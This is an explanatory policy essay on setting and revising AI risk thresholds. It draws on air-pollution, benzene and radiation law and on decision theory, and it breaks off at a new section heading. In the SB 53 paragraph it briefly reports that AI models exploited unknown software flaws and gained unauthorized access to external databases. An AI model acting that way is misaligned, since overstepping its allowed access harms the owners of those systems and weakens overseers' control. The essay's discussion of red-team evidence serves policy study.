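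On August 28, the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The Kentucky Attorney General and other states filed a second petition. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reported that the limit's legal status had not changed as of November 17.

The EPA also has to designate which areas meet the limit and which violate it. After it missed the legal deadline, a federal court in California gave it until February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). On October 2 the agency wrote to states, territories and certain tribes about its intended designations, while saying it did not think anyone should implement the limit. Once the EPA makes its designations, states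 with violating areas must write plans to clean the air. An area designated in 2027 would ordinarily have until the end of 2033 to comply.

The decisions affect many people. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* reports that 21 million people lived in areas violating the 12-microgram limit in 2020. *Assessing 2024 PM2.5 Standard Implementation So Far*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts more than 75 million people in counties above 9 micrograms. Some of those counties may dispute their readings. Jones reports concerns that a widely used type of monitor reads too high, and states can ask the EPA to exclude biased data. For a county just over the limit, the choice of monitor could determine whether it needs a plan.

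### How much proof the courts have required

Three court decisions show how differently legislatures can set the burden of proof. *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerned lead in gasoline. At the time, the Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. Ethyl, which made lead additives, objected that nobody had shown that lead from gasoline harmed anyone. People also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, and researchers could not cleanly separate the sources.

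The full D.C. Circuit upheld the order five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger does not require actual harm, so the EPA needed to find only a significant risk. Because risk depends on both probability and severity, a small chance of grave harm can justify action, as can a large chance of lesser harm. The EPA could infer the risk from several suggestive studies even if none was conclusive. Cost played no part in finding the danger, but the agency had to consider other feasible ways of meeting emission standards before restricting the additive.

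Congress endorsed this approach in 1977 by changing the wording to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Later evidence also supported the EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline.

**The Benzene case** (1980) required more of the regulator, under a different law. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of the evidence of leukemia came from workers exposed to levels well above 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that since nobody could identify a safe level of a carcinogen, it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

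The Supreme Court struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, wrote that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, and that a new limit would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from gasoline fumes significant. OSHA did not need certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that this would leave workers unprotected whenever the evidence was too poor to estimate the risk.

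The lead opinion left open whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court decided that OSHA did not have to, although industry had to be able to comply with its limits. In 1987 OSHA adopted the same benzene limit of 1 part per million. It estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at the new one. The Court's demand for an estimate led to a much better argument for the limit but delayed it by nine years.

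*Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) concerned the EPA's 1997 limits on particles and ozone. Both are "nonthreshold" pollutants, which may do some harm at any concentration above zero. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit found the EPA's health considerations reasonable but saw no "determinate criterion for drawing lines", because any limit above zero would allow some harm and a slightly lower one would always allow less. It concluded that Congress had unconstitutionally given legislative power to the agency.

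The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the EPA must find a limit "requisite" to protect health, meaning neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, but can do so without identifying a perfectly safe level. It also held that the agency may not consider cost when it sets the limit, though states can consider it later when they decide how to clean the air. Opponents of the 9-microgram limit challenged the bar on considering cost by citing *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Court required the agency to consider cost under another part of the Act. When the EPA changed sides in November 2025, it too argued that it should have considered costs. The D.C. Circuit rejected these arguments in 2026, partly because *Michigan* concerned different wording.

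None of these rulings binds an AI regulator, because each interprets a particular statute. But the wording of an AI law could have similar effects. Under the *Ethyl* standard, a regulator could argue that the severity of an epidemic makes up for weak evidence that a model would help cause one. The Benzene standard would push the regulator toward a numerical estimate such as Righetti's, and the developer would challenge the estimate's uncertain inputs.

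### Radiation at doses too low to study

Particle researchers eventually found evidence of harm at lower concentrations. With radiation, they may never be able to check the part of the curve that matters most for regulation. Regulators generally use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that

extra cancer risk = k × dose

where k is a constant that researchers estimate mainly from people who received higher doses, especially survivors of the atomic bombs. The model extends the line down to zero, so half the dose carries half the extra risk and no dose is entirely safe. A 2006 review by the US National Academies, known as BEIR VII, estimated that a dose of 100 millisieverts would cause cancer in about 1 person in 100, while 42 of the 100 would get cancer from other causes. At 1 millisievert, the usual US annual limit for a member of the public from a licensed nuclear site, the line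 gives about 1 extra cancer in 10,000 people.

An effect that small is nearly impossible to detect. When the dose falls by a factor of 10, so does the expected effect, but the random variation in ordinary cancers stays about the same, so a study needs roughly 100 times as many people. If 50,000 people were enough at 100 millisieverts, researchers would need 5 million at 10 and 500 million at 1. Even then, small differences in smoking could have a larger effect than the radiation.

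Supporters of the model argue that even a single track of radiation can damage DNA, and that studies of people with lower doses mostly fit the line. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson et al., 2023) followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. The rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, a unit that for this kind of radiation equals about 1,000 millisieverts. Among workers who received less than a tenth of a gray, the estimated slope was steeper but less certain. In 2018 the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements reviewed 29 studies and judged that 20 gave the model at least some support.

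Opponents reply that cells repair much of the damage, so low doses may carry less risk than the line implies, or none. They point to places such as Kerala in India, where natural radiation is unusually high but a large study found no clear excess of cancer. They also argue that overstating the risk causes harm. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the 2011 disaster, including long evacuations, while radiation has caused few deaths or none. Some of those evacuations would have been hard to avoid under any model, but the example shows that a cautious assumption can also cause harm.

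In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the model to justify fixed dose limits and a further duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the model because it found the evidence for an alternative unconvincing. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called the model flawed and required the commission to reconsider both the model and the duty, with final rules due by November 2026. In January 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, moved to drop the duty from the Department of Energy's rules.

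No study had settled the low-dose question in the meantime. The two governments differed mainly over which error they would rather risk. The linear model seems a reasonable default, since the worker studies support it better than they support a safe threshold, but those studies cannot show that it holds at 1 millisievert. A regulator who adopts such a rule should defend it as a choice about caution, because if officials present it as a scientific finding, a later government can attack the whole rule by pointing to the gap in the data.

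### Keeping protection when a standard changes

Replacing a standard can create a gap in which the old duties have ended and the new ones have not begun. The Clean Air Act has rules against such backsliding. The EPA can relax a health standard if the science supports it, but within 12 months of doing so it must require areas that had not met the old standard to keep controls at least as strict as before.

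The wording covers only a relaxed standard, but in 1997 the EPA tightened its ozone standard by replacing a limit on one-hour averages with a limit on eight-hour averages. Some areas fell into a milder category under the new system. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit ruled that these areas could not drop controls they had needed under the old limit. Congress would have had little reason to preserve controls when a standard became weaker but let them lapse when it became stricter.

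When the EPA replaced its sulfur dioxide limits in 2010, it kept the old limits in force in most areas until one year after designating those areas under the new limit. In areas that violated the old limits, it kept them in force until it had approved a plan to meet the new one.

These rules make it safer to retire an outdated indicator, but if the old standard caused false triggers, keeping its controls would prolong a burden that protects nobody. A rule against backsliding is therefore easier to justify when the old standard was too weak or incomplete than when it measured the wrong thing.

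### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Air monitors measure the pollution people breathe, while a score on a virology test describes only the model, which is one part of the danger. Air regulators can also check a suspect monitor by placing a reference instrument beside it. Nobody has one for a model's ability to help an attacker, so a dispute over a score near the threshold is harder to resolve.

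Pollution also affects enough people for researchers to count deaths. Di and colleagues (2017), in *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population*, studied nearly 61 million older Americans and found that death rates rose with fine-particle pollution even below 12 micrograms per cubic meter. AI researchers might be able to run similar studies of common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, if companies shared data on use and outcomes. They cannot study an AI-assisted epidemic this way because none has happened. Even the disputed line for low-dose radiation risk is extended from cancers observed at higher doses, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable cases to extend from.

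The hazard from particles changes slowly, so a limit that is several years out of date still gives people some protection. The EPA's off-cycle revision took almost 33 months from announcement to publication, and the ordinary reviews took much longer. AI developers release new models every few months, and a test can saturate between releases. An AI regulator could likewise separate a lasting duty from the parts that can be replaced, but on the EPA's timetable it would often apply a threshold designed for models no longer in use.

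## Setting the trigger and matching the consequence to the evidence

Decision theory gives a formula for the trade-off between probability and severity in the *Ethyl* ruling. A rule-writer can use this formula to decide how likely danger must be before a duty begins.

### The decision rule

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict a model that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, given the evidence so far. Let C be the cost of a false trigger, such as the research that scientists could not do with a harmless model, and let L be the loss from a missed trigger. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × L. The regulator should therefore restrict the model when

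p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed trigger and a false one are equally harmful, the threshold is a 50% probability that action is warranted. If a missed trigger is nine times as harmful as a false one, the threshold falls to 10%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above.

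In the medical version, B measures how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. L should likewise include only the harm that the restriction would prevent, minus what legitimate users would lose. If attackers could get the same help from another company's model, L is small no matter how capable this one is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to focus on this "marginal risk". Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's framework that covers a catastrophic outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools.

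The other mistake is double counting. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that it happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, such as a new blood clot. Similarly, a "dangerous" model could mean one that can help a novice make a weapon, or one that will lead to an epidemic. Suppose a model with this capability has a 1% chance of leading to an epidemic. That 1% belongs in L under the first definition and in p under the second. A regulator who included it in both would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of 100.

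### A worked example

Suppose regulators think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a missed trigger would do 50 times as much harm as a false one. The threshold for restricting the model is then a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of danger. Without a test, they should restrict the model because 5% is above that threshold.

Now suppose the regulators have a test that is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would flag 45 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones, so a model that tests positive has a 32% chance of being dangerous (45 out of 140). It would pass 5 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so a model that tests negative has a 0.6% chance (5 out of 860). Because 32% is above the regulators' 2% line and 0.6% is below it, a positive result supports the restriction and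 a negative one, if they trust the test, clears the model. About two thirds of the models restricted after a positive result would be safe, and regulators accept these false triggers when they set the line at 2%.

Experts who dispute a metric often doubt that it has anything to do with the danger. Suppose that an irrelevant test would come back negative 90% of the time, whether or not the model was dangerous, and let d be the probability that this test is irrelevant. A dangerous model then tests negative with probability

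(1 − d) × 10% + d × 90%

while a safe model still tests negative 90% of the time. If d is 10%, a negative result lowers the chance of danger to 1.0%. If d is 30%, it lowers it to 1.95%, barely under the line, and if d is 50%, to 2.8%. Once doubt about the test's relevance passes about 30%, a negative result no longer clears the model.

In this example, a positive result supports restriction however much the regulators doubt the test, because even a worthless test leaves them at their original 5%, which was already high enough for them to restrict the model. Doubt about a test moves people back toward the decision they would have made without it. If a missed trigger were only ten times as bad as a false one, the threshold for restriction would be 9%. The regulators would then have released the model without the test, and doubt about a positive result would favor release. A dispute about a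 metric is therefore not in itself an argument for or against a binding rule.

Repeating the same test does little to remove doubt about its relevance, because repeating an irrelevant test doesn't make it relevant. With 30% doubt, even an endless run of negative results could not lower the chance of danger below about 1.6%. With more than 38% doubt, no number of repeats would clear the model. The regulators would need a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory trial alongside a written test.

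*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same decision rule to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is as informative as the negative result in the example. A fixed list of prompts provides much weaker evidence when harmful answers are rare. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model does so half as often, testers need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to get evidence as strong as one failed campaign.

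A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence about which kind a given model is. Kaur recommends measuring the campaign's success rate on a model known to have the dangerous capability, as a positive control. Developers often build such models but almost never report that rate. They also need to estimate how often the campaign succeeds against safe models, which is harder.

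### Changing the costs

The decision depends heavily on how much worse a missed trigger is than a false one. The table uses the same 5% starting estimate and 90% accurate test.

| Loss from a missed trigger | Line | With no test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × C | 33% | Release | Release | Release |
| 10 × C | 9% | Release | Release | Restrict, unless doubt exceeds 89% |
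| 50 × C | 2% | Restrict | Release, unless doubt exceeds 30% | Restrict |
| 100 × C | 1% | Restrict | Release, unless doubt exceeds 9% | Restrict |
| 200 × C | 0.5% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

In the top and bottom rows, the test cannot change the decision, so there is no reason to run it for that purpose. Pauker and Kassirer made this point about medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should treat without testing above the upper one, neither test nor treat below the lower one, and test only in between. When L is 50 times C, the corresponding thresholds for this test are about 15% and 0.2%. Including the cost of the test itself would bring them closer together.

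All these inputs are invented, and real estimates would be hard to defend. The top of Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths in one AI scenario is about 250 times the bottom. The losses in the table differ by a factor of only 100, yet they lead to every decision from always releasing the model to always restricting it. A regulator could use the average of the range, but the worst cases would largely determine that average.

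People may also disagree about how to count deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of Dutch nuclear regulators, who require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely, whereas counting every death equally would require it to be only ten times less likely. *The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) objects that the benefits and the damage fall on different people, and that the person making the calculation may have billions invested in going ahead. Adding up C and L hides this, so somebody with public authority should set the threshold.

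The formula is more useful for checking a decision than for making one. For example, a regulator who would release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous treats a missed trigger as less than 19 times as bad as a false one. Critics can ask the regulator to defend that figure even if nobody can measure it.

### A ladder of consequences

Regulators can usually choose measures between doing nothing and banning a model. Each measure has its own drawbacks and prevents its own share of the harm, so each has its own threshold for triggering it.

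Suppose that limiting a model to vetted users would prevent 80% of the loss in the worked example, at a fifth of the cost of withholding it from everyone. Limiting access is then justified above a probability of about 0.5%. Withholding the model entirely would prevent only the remaining 20% of the loss, at four fifths of the cost, so going that far is justified only above about 7%. At the original 5%, regulators should limit access but not withhold the model. They should withhold it if a positive result raises the probability to 32%. A trusted negative result would lower the probability to 0.6%, which barely justifies limiting access.

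| Consequence | Main cost if the model is harmless | How reversible it is | Evidence that can justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | Testers' time, and a delay if release has to wait | Fully, apart from the time | A large amount of training compute, or a score that no longer rules out danger |
| Disclosure | Staff time and some trade secrets | A confidential report stays contained, but nobody can recall a publication | An accurately measured score, even if experts dispute what it means |
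| Stronger security | Money and slower work inside the company | Mostly | Credible signs of the capability when the model's filters are off |
| Limited access | Blocked requests and excluded users | Mostly, if it is brief | Several kinds of evidence that the model adds to what attackers already have |
| Delay | Everyone loses the model for a time | The company can release it later, but cannot recover the lost time | Evidence of the capability and a route to harm that lesser measures would leave open |
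| Prohibition | Everyone loses the model indefinitely | The law can change, but the company may have abandoned the work | Strong evidence of the capability and its link to grave harm, with no adequate lesser measure |

The evidence in the last column is a judgment about typical cases. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter that leads to scrutiny and precautions such as security. They treat capability thresholds as the main trigger for stronger measures, including a pause. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold in roughly this way. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure it.

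Disclosure prevents little harm by itself, but it lets someone else act. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The company could also be required to run in-depth tests, perhaps by outsiders. A disputed metric can justify either duty, because a notice or a further test is useful even if the alarm is false.

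Security should come early on the ladder because a company cannot recover stolen weights and because security measures mainly burden the developer. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. The company also added filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters used moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, so requiring them should take somewhat better evidence than requiring security measures.

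Regulators also have a stronger reason to delay a release while they wait for a test result if the developer couldn't easily reverse it, for example because anyone could download the model's weights. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

### Acting early as a precaution

People who favor binding rules early argue mainly that L is very large. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* cites the 1992 Rio Declaration, which said that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible harm. The agency argues that timely policy requires weaker evidence than scientific proof of cause. Only 5 of the 34 histories it reviewed described precautionary action. Officials took more than 40 years to apply what researchers had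 learned about tobacco and lung cancer.

Those histories mostly concern hazards that turned out to be real, so they are better evidence of the harm from missed triggers than of how often early warnings are right. The agency's review also examined 88 alleged false alarms and treated them as further support for precaution. But even if every early warning about chemicals had been right, that would not establish how likely an AI model is to be dangerous.

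Waiting does not always produce evidence. Makers of leaded gasoline had a near monopoly on research into its effects from 1925 until the 1970s. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that calls for stronger evidence also helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. AI companies likewise control access to their models and much of the data on how those models are used, so a rule that requires proof before action should also require companies to help produce it.

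*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, answers critics who cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein against precaution. Sunstein accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that a cost-benefit analysis can itself support precaution when AI is closely connected to other systems, because one failure may cause others. Such cascades increase L in the formula.

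Opponents dispute both p and C. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes, argues that regulating AI now for existential risks would obstruct extraordinary benefits. Critics also consider the threat distant and unlikely, and would rather wait until regulators know more. Their argument is strongest against a precaution that sets no upper limit on L. If the possible loss is treated as infinite, the line falls to zero and no test can clear any model, including one that might help doctors stop an epidemic. Advocates of early action therefore need to estimate a finite loss, or argue only for measures with a C low enough to justify without an estimate.

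### Gathering evidence first

California's "trust but verify" approach responds mainly to uncertainty about p and about the tests. Bommasani and colleagues, who first proposed it, recommend disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They argue that companies have much of the relevant expertise but others should be able to check their claims. Regulators who understood the danger better could write a rule that prevents more harm, and they would be less likely to entrench an ineffective one.

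Bommasani and colleagues accept modeling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, so their position doesn't require waiting for deaths. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Casper and colleagues, despite their warning, also want the first rules to make it easier to identify and study risks. The two sides can therefore agree on testing and disclosure but still disagree about what a developer may do in the meantime.

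The decision rule also determines whether regulators should restrict the model during that waiting period. Suppose that a test takes three months, and that both the cost of a restriction and the loss from a dangerous model in the worked example build up evenly over a year. Restricting the model during the test has an expected cost of about 0.24C, compared with about 0.63C for releasing it, so regulators should restrict it. If the starting probability that the model is dangerous were 1%, the expected costs would be about 0.25C and 0.13C, and regulators should allow the release.

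Disclosure is also not enough if it reveals danger but nobody has the power to act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also call SB 53, California's law, a first step. They report that since it passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. This evidence strengthens the case for adding binding decisions to disclosure.

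### Setting the acceptable risk first

Koessler and colleagues argue that society should decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone decides which capabilities are too dangerous. A regulator or company would set a limit on risk, model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on these thresholds.

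For example, in Righetti's scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan, which raises the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. Suppose a regulator would accept an increase of at most 0.1 points. If risk rose in proportion to the help, the threshold would be a model that enabled about an extra 1.2% of graduates and helped proportionately less with planning. No existing trial could detect such a small difference, so the regulator would need an easier test and a margin for error.

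The main dispute is over who sets the threshold C/(C + L), and when. A company that sets it after seeing the results can persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting risk limits. Using the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons would also direct safety work toward the larger risk. Companies had mostly based their thresholds on whether a capability could cause great harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

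This approach needs a credible estimate of p, but companies would have a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform capability thresholds and release decisions without determining them. A regulator who adopts their approach still has to decide what happens when risk limits and capability thresholds conflict.

Other industries differ widely on where to set the limit. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death for a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An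 AI rule could use the same structure, with prohibition above the upper limit and measures such as security and limited access between the two.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must use their own definitions of acceptable risk to decide whether to develop or release a model, so two companies could estimate the same level of risk and lawfully make opposite decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists making criteria for acceptable risk consistent and comparable as an unsolved problem.

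### The "cannot rule out" standard

Like US drug law, an AI rule has to determine who bears the risk of inconclusive evidence. It can impose a duty once someone shows that a model is dangerous or, under a "cannot rule out" standard, unless someone shows that the model is not.

Anthropic applied the second standard in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards. The company released the model with them, without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove them if later evidence showed that the model did not need them.

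A month earlier, OpenAI had handled similar uncertainty differently. It reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but treated its threshold as not yet crossed. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of the reported biology tests, and that the company did not explain why it thought the model lacked the dangerous capability. A "cannot rule out" standard would have required that explanation. OpenAI itself used the phrase later, in a 2026 decision about cyberattacks.

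In the worked example, a law that required officials to show that danger was more likely than not would not restrict the model even after a positive result, because 32% is below 50%. A law that required the developer to bring the probability below 2% would restrict it even without a test. The two laws differ in the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, and in the burden of proof, which is who loses if nobody produces that evidence.

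*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers should bear the burden of proof because companies in mature high-risk industries already do. *Shifting the burden of proof* adds a practical reason: developers have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside auditors. Putting the burden on developers also gives them a reason to test, as a provisional restriction does, whereas they benefit from not knowing about a danger if a regulator has to prove it.

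The main objection is that nobody may be able to meet the standard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but cannot establish an upper limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly argues that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) cannot rule out unknown risks. If "rule out" means certainty, the duty applies to every advanced model forever. The developer might then stop trying to meet the standard, or claim to have met it based on a judgment that outsiders cannot check.

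A rule can avoid this by setting a probability threshold and naming the evidence that would satisfy it. In the worked example, a result has to be at least 2.6 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one to bring the probability below the threshold. By Kaur's formula, that takes about 1,900 prompts without a harmful answer if a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. If many prompts are variations on the same few templates, the number could more than triple. If a dangerous model fails only once in 100,000 prompts, the test needs about 190,000, almost twice Kaur's practical limit. For a harm that rare, the rule should require other evidence, such as a red-team campaign that has succeeded on a model known to be dangerous.

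The rule also needs a margin for the chance that the test is irrelevant. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's Code requires a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in a model's evaluations. In the worked example, one negative result would lift the restriction if the developer could persuade an independent reviewer that the chance of irrelevance was only 10%. If that chance stayed at 50%, the restriction would remain however many times the developer repeated the test.

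## Writing a threshold that can be revised

A threshold needs revising when its test saturates, when developers learn to lower their scores, or when researchers change their minds about what the test measures. If a statute specifies the test, only the legislature can revise it. US air quality law avoids this by separating the duty to protect health from the indicator and the limit, which officials have changed several times. Drafters of AI rules can do the same, but they have to plan for faster changes and for periods when nobody has a valid test.

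### What goes where

The drafter can divide the rule into three layers. The statute states the harm to prevent and what a developer must do. An annex or technical standard, which the regulator can amend, specifies the indicator and its level. Guidance explains how to run the test. The time limits below are suggestions, chosen because developers release new models every few months.

| Layer | Contents | Who may change it | How fast | What they must show |
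|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The harm, the duty and the burden of proof | The legislature | Years | A public case that priorities or the hazard have changed |
| Annex | The indicator, its level and the evidence that can rebut it | The regulator, after public comment | Six months, or at once for a temporary tightening | Published evidence that the new version tracks the hazard at least as well as the old one |
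| Guidance | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, grading and margin of error | The regulator's technical staff | Weeks | New test results for a few reference models |

In the virology example, the statute would refer to the help a model gives novices in making a biological weapon. The annex would name the Virology Capabilities Test and the threshold score, and the guidance would tell testers whether to give the model search tools. A drafter can check this division by asking whether someone who thinks the virology test is worthless could still support the statute. If not, the statute probably still contains part of the disputed theory.

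Changes to the guidance can matter as much as changes to the level. Suppose the level in the annex is 45%, and a model answers 40% of the problems correctly with one attempt at each and 55% with five. If staff changed the guidance from one attempt to five, they would trigger a duty for that model without changing the annex. Staff should therefore retest the reference models with any new method before adopting it. If any of those models crosses the threshold in either direction, the change should go through the slower procedure for the annex.

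*Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends definitions that governments can update more quickly and reliably. But this flexibility also lets a regulator who dislikes the law weaken it quickly, and it makes planning harder for companies. Most of the remaining drafting work is to limit how officials and developers can use the flexibility.

### Clauses for predictable failures

A review date requires officials to re-examine a threshold that might otherwise stay in force through neglect. The EPA has missed every five-year deadline for its particle standards, so a date alone is a weak safeguard. An AI rule can also start a review early if, for example, half of newly tested models reach the threshold. The rule should specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. If the threshold lapsed, developers would gain from delay, so a better arrangement is for an independent panel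 to recommend a level that takes effect after 90 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for rejecting it.

The rule should also require someone to confirm the metric, and should name who runs the study, who pays for it and when it must begin. Otherwise, a provisional measure can become permanent without evidence, as drug regulators have found. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers pay proportional shares of the cost of administering the law. A legislature could fund validation studies the same way, which would let the regulator choose the researchers while the companies pay.

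A clause on replacement indicators prevents a period with no working test after one fails. The regulator should prepare a second test before the first one fails and run both on the same models. If the old test puts 12 of 20 models above its threshold, the regulator should set the new test's threshold so that the same 12 are above it, unless there is evidence that one of them is harmless or that one of the other 8 is dangerous. Without this comparison, changing the test could unintentionally tighten or loosen the rule.

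The rule also needs a default for when no valid test exists, because a duty that depends on a test result might otherwise never begin. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. There were no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop these methods later with the companies whose models it would measure. It also left "severe risk" undefined, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depended on the term. The institute warned that if Congress displaced state laws first, neither state nor federal rules might work for a period.

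For a grave hazard, a reasonable default is stronger security and access limited to vetted users, for a fixed period. This gives developers a reason to help produce a test, which they would lack if the default imposed no duty. Prohibition would usually be too severe a response to a capability that nobody can measure.

A rebuttal clause limits false triggers by letting a developer show that a model is harmless despite its score. The clause should specify what evidence counts, who judges it and how long they have, and the duty should apply until they decide. Rebuttal can't correct the opposite error, in which a dangerous model scores below the threshold, so the regulator also needs the power to designate such a model after publishing the evidence and hearing the developer's response.

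Officials may be tempted to raise a threshold when a valuable model is about to cross it. A rule against loosening thresholds without evidence would require them to first publish evidence at least as strong as the evidence for the existing level. Requiring proof of safety would go too far, because a level that began as a guess could then become almost permanent.

State laws already contain a limited version of this safeguard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers in California, New York and Illinois can meet certain state duties by following federal standards instead. In California and New York, a federal standard for incident reporting qualifies only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The state must withdraw its approval if the federal standard no longer meets that requirement.

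A transition clause covers models released before a threshold changes. Without one, the rule might exempt those models permanently or shut down services immediately. A developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts within a fixed period, such as 90 days. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the clause can only require the developer to stop distributing it and warn the regulator. This is a reason to set a stricter threshold for downloadable models before their release.

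Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers can use that year to write their frameworks and find auditors, though the public will not yet have the protection of the required frameworks or audits.

### The EU's presumption

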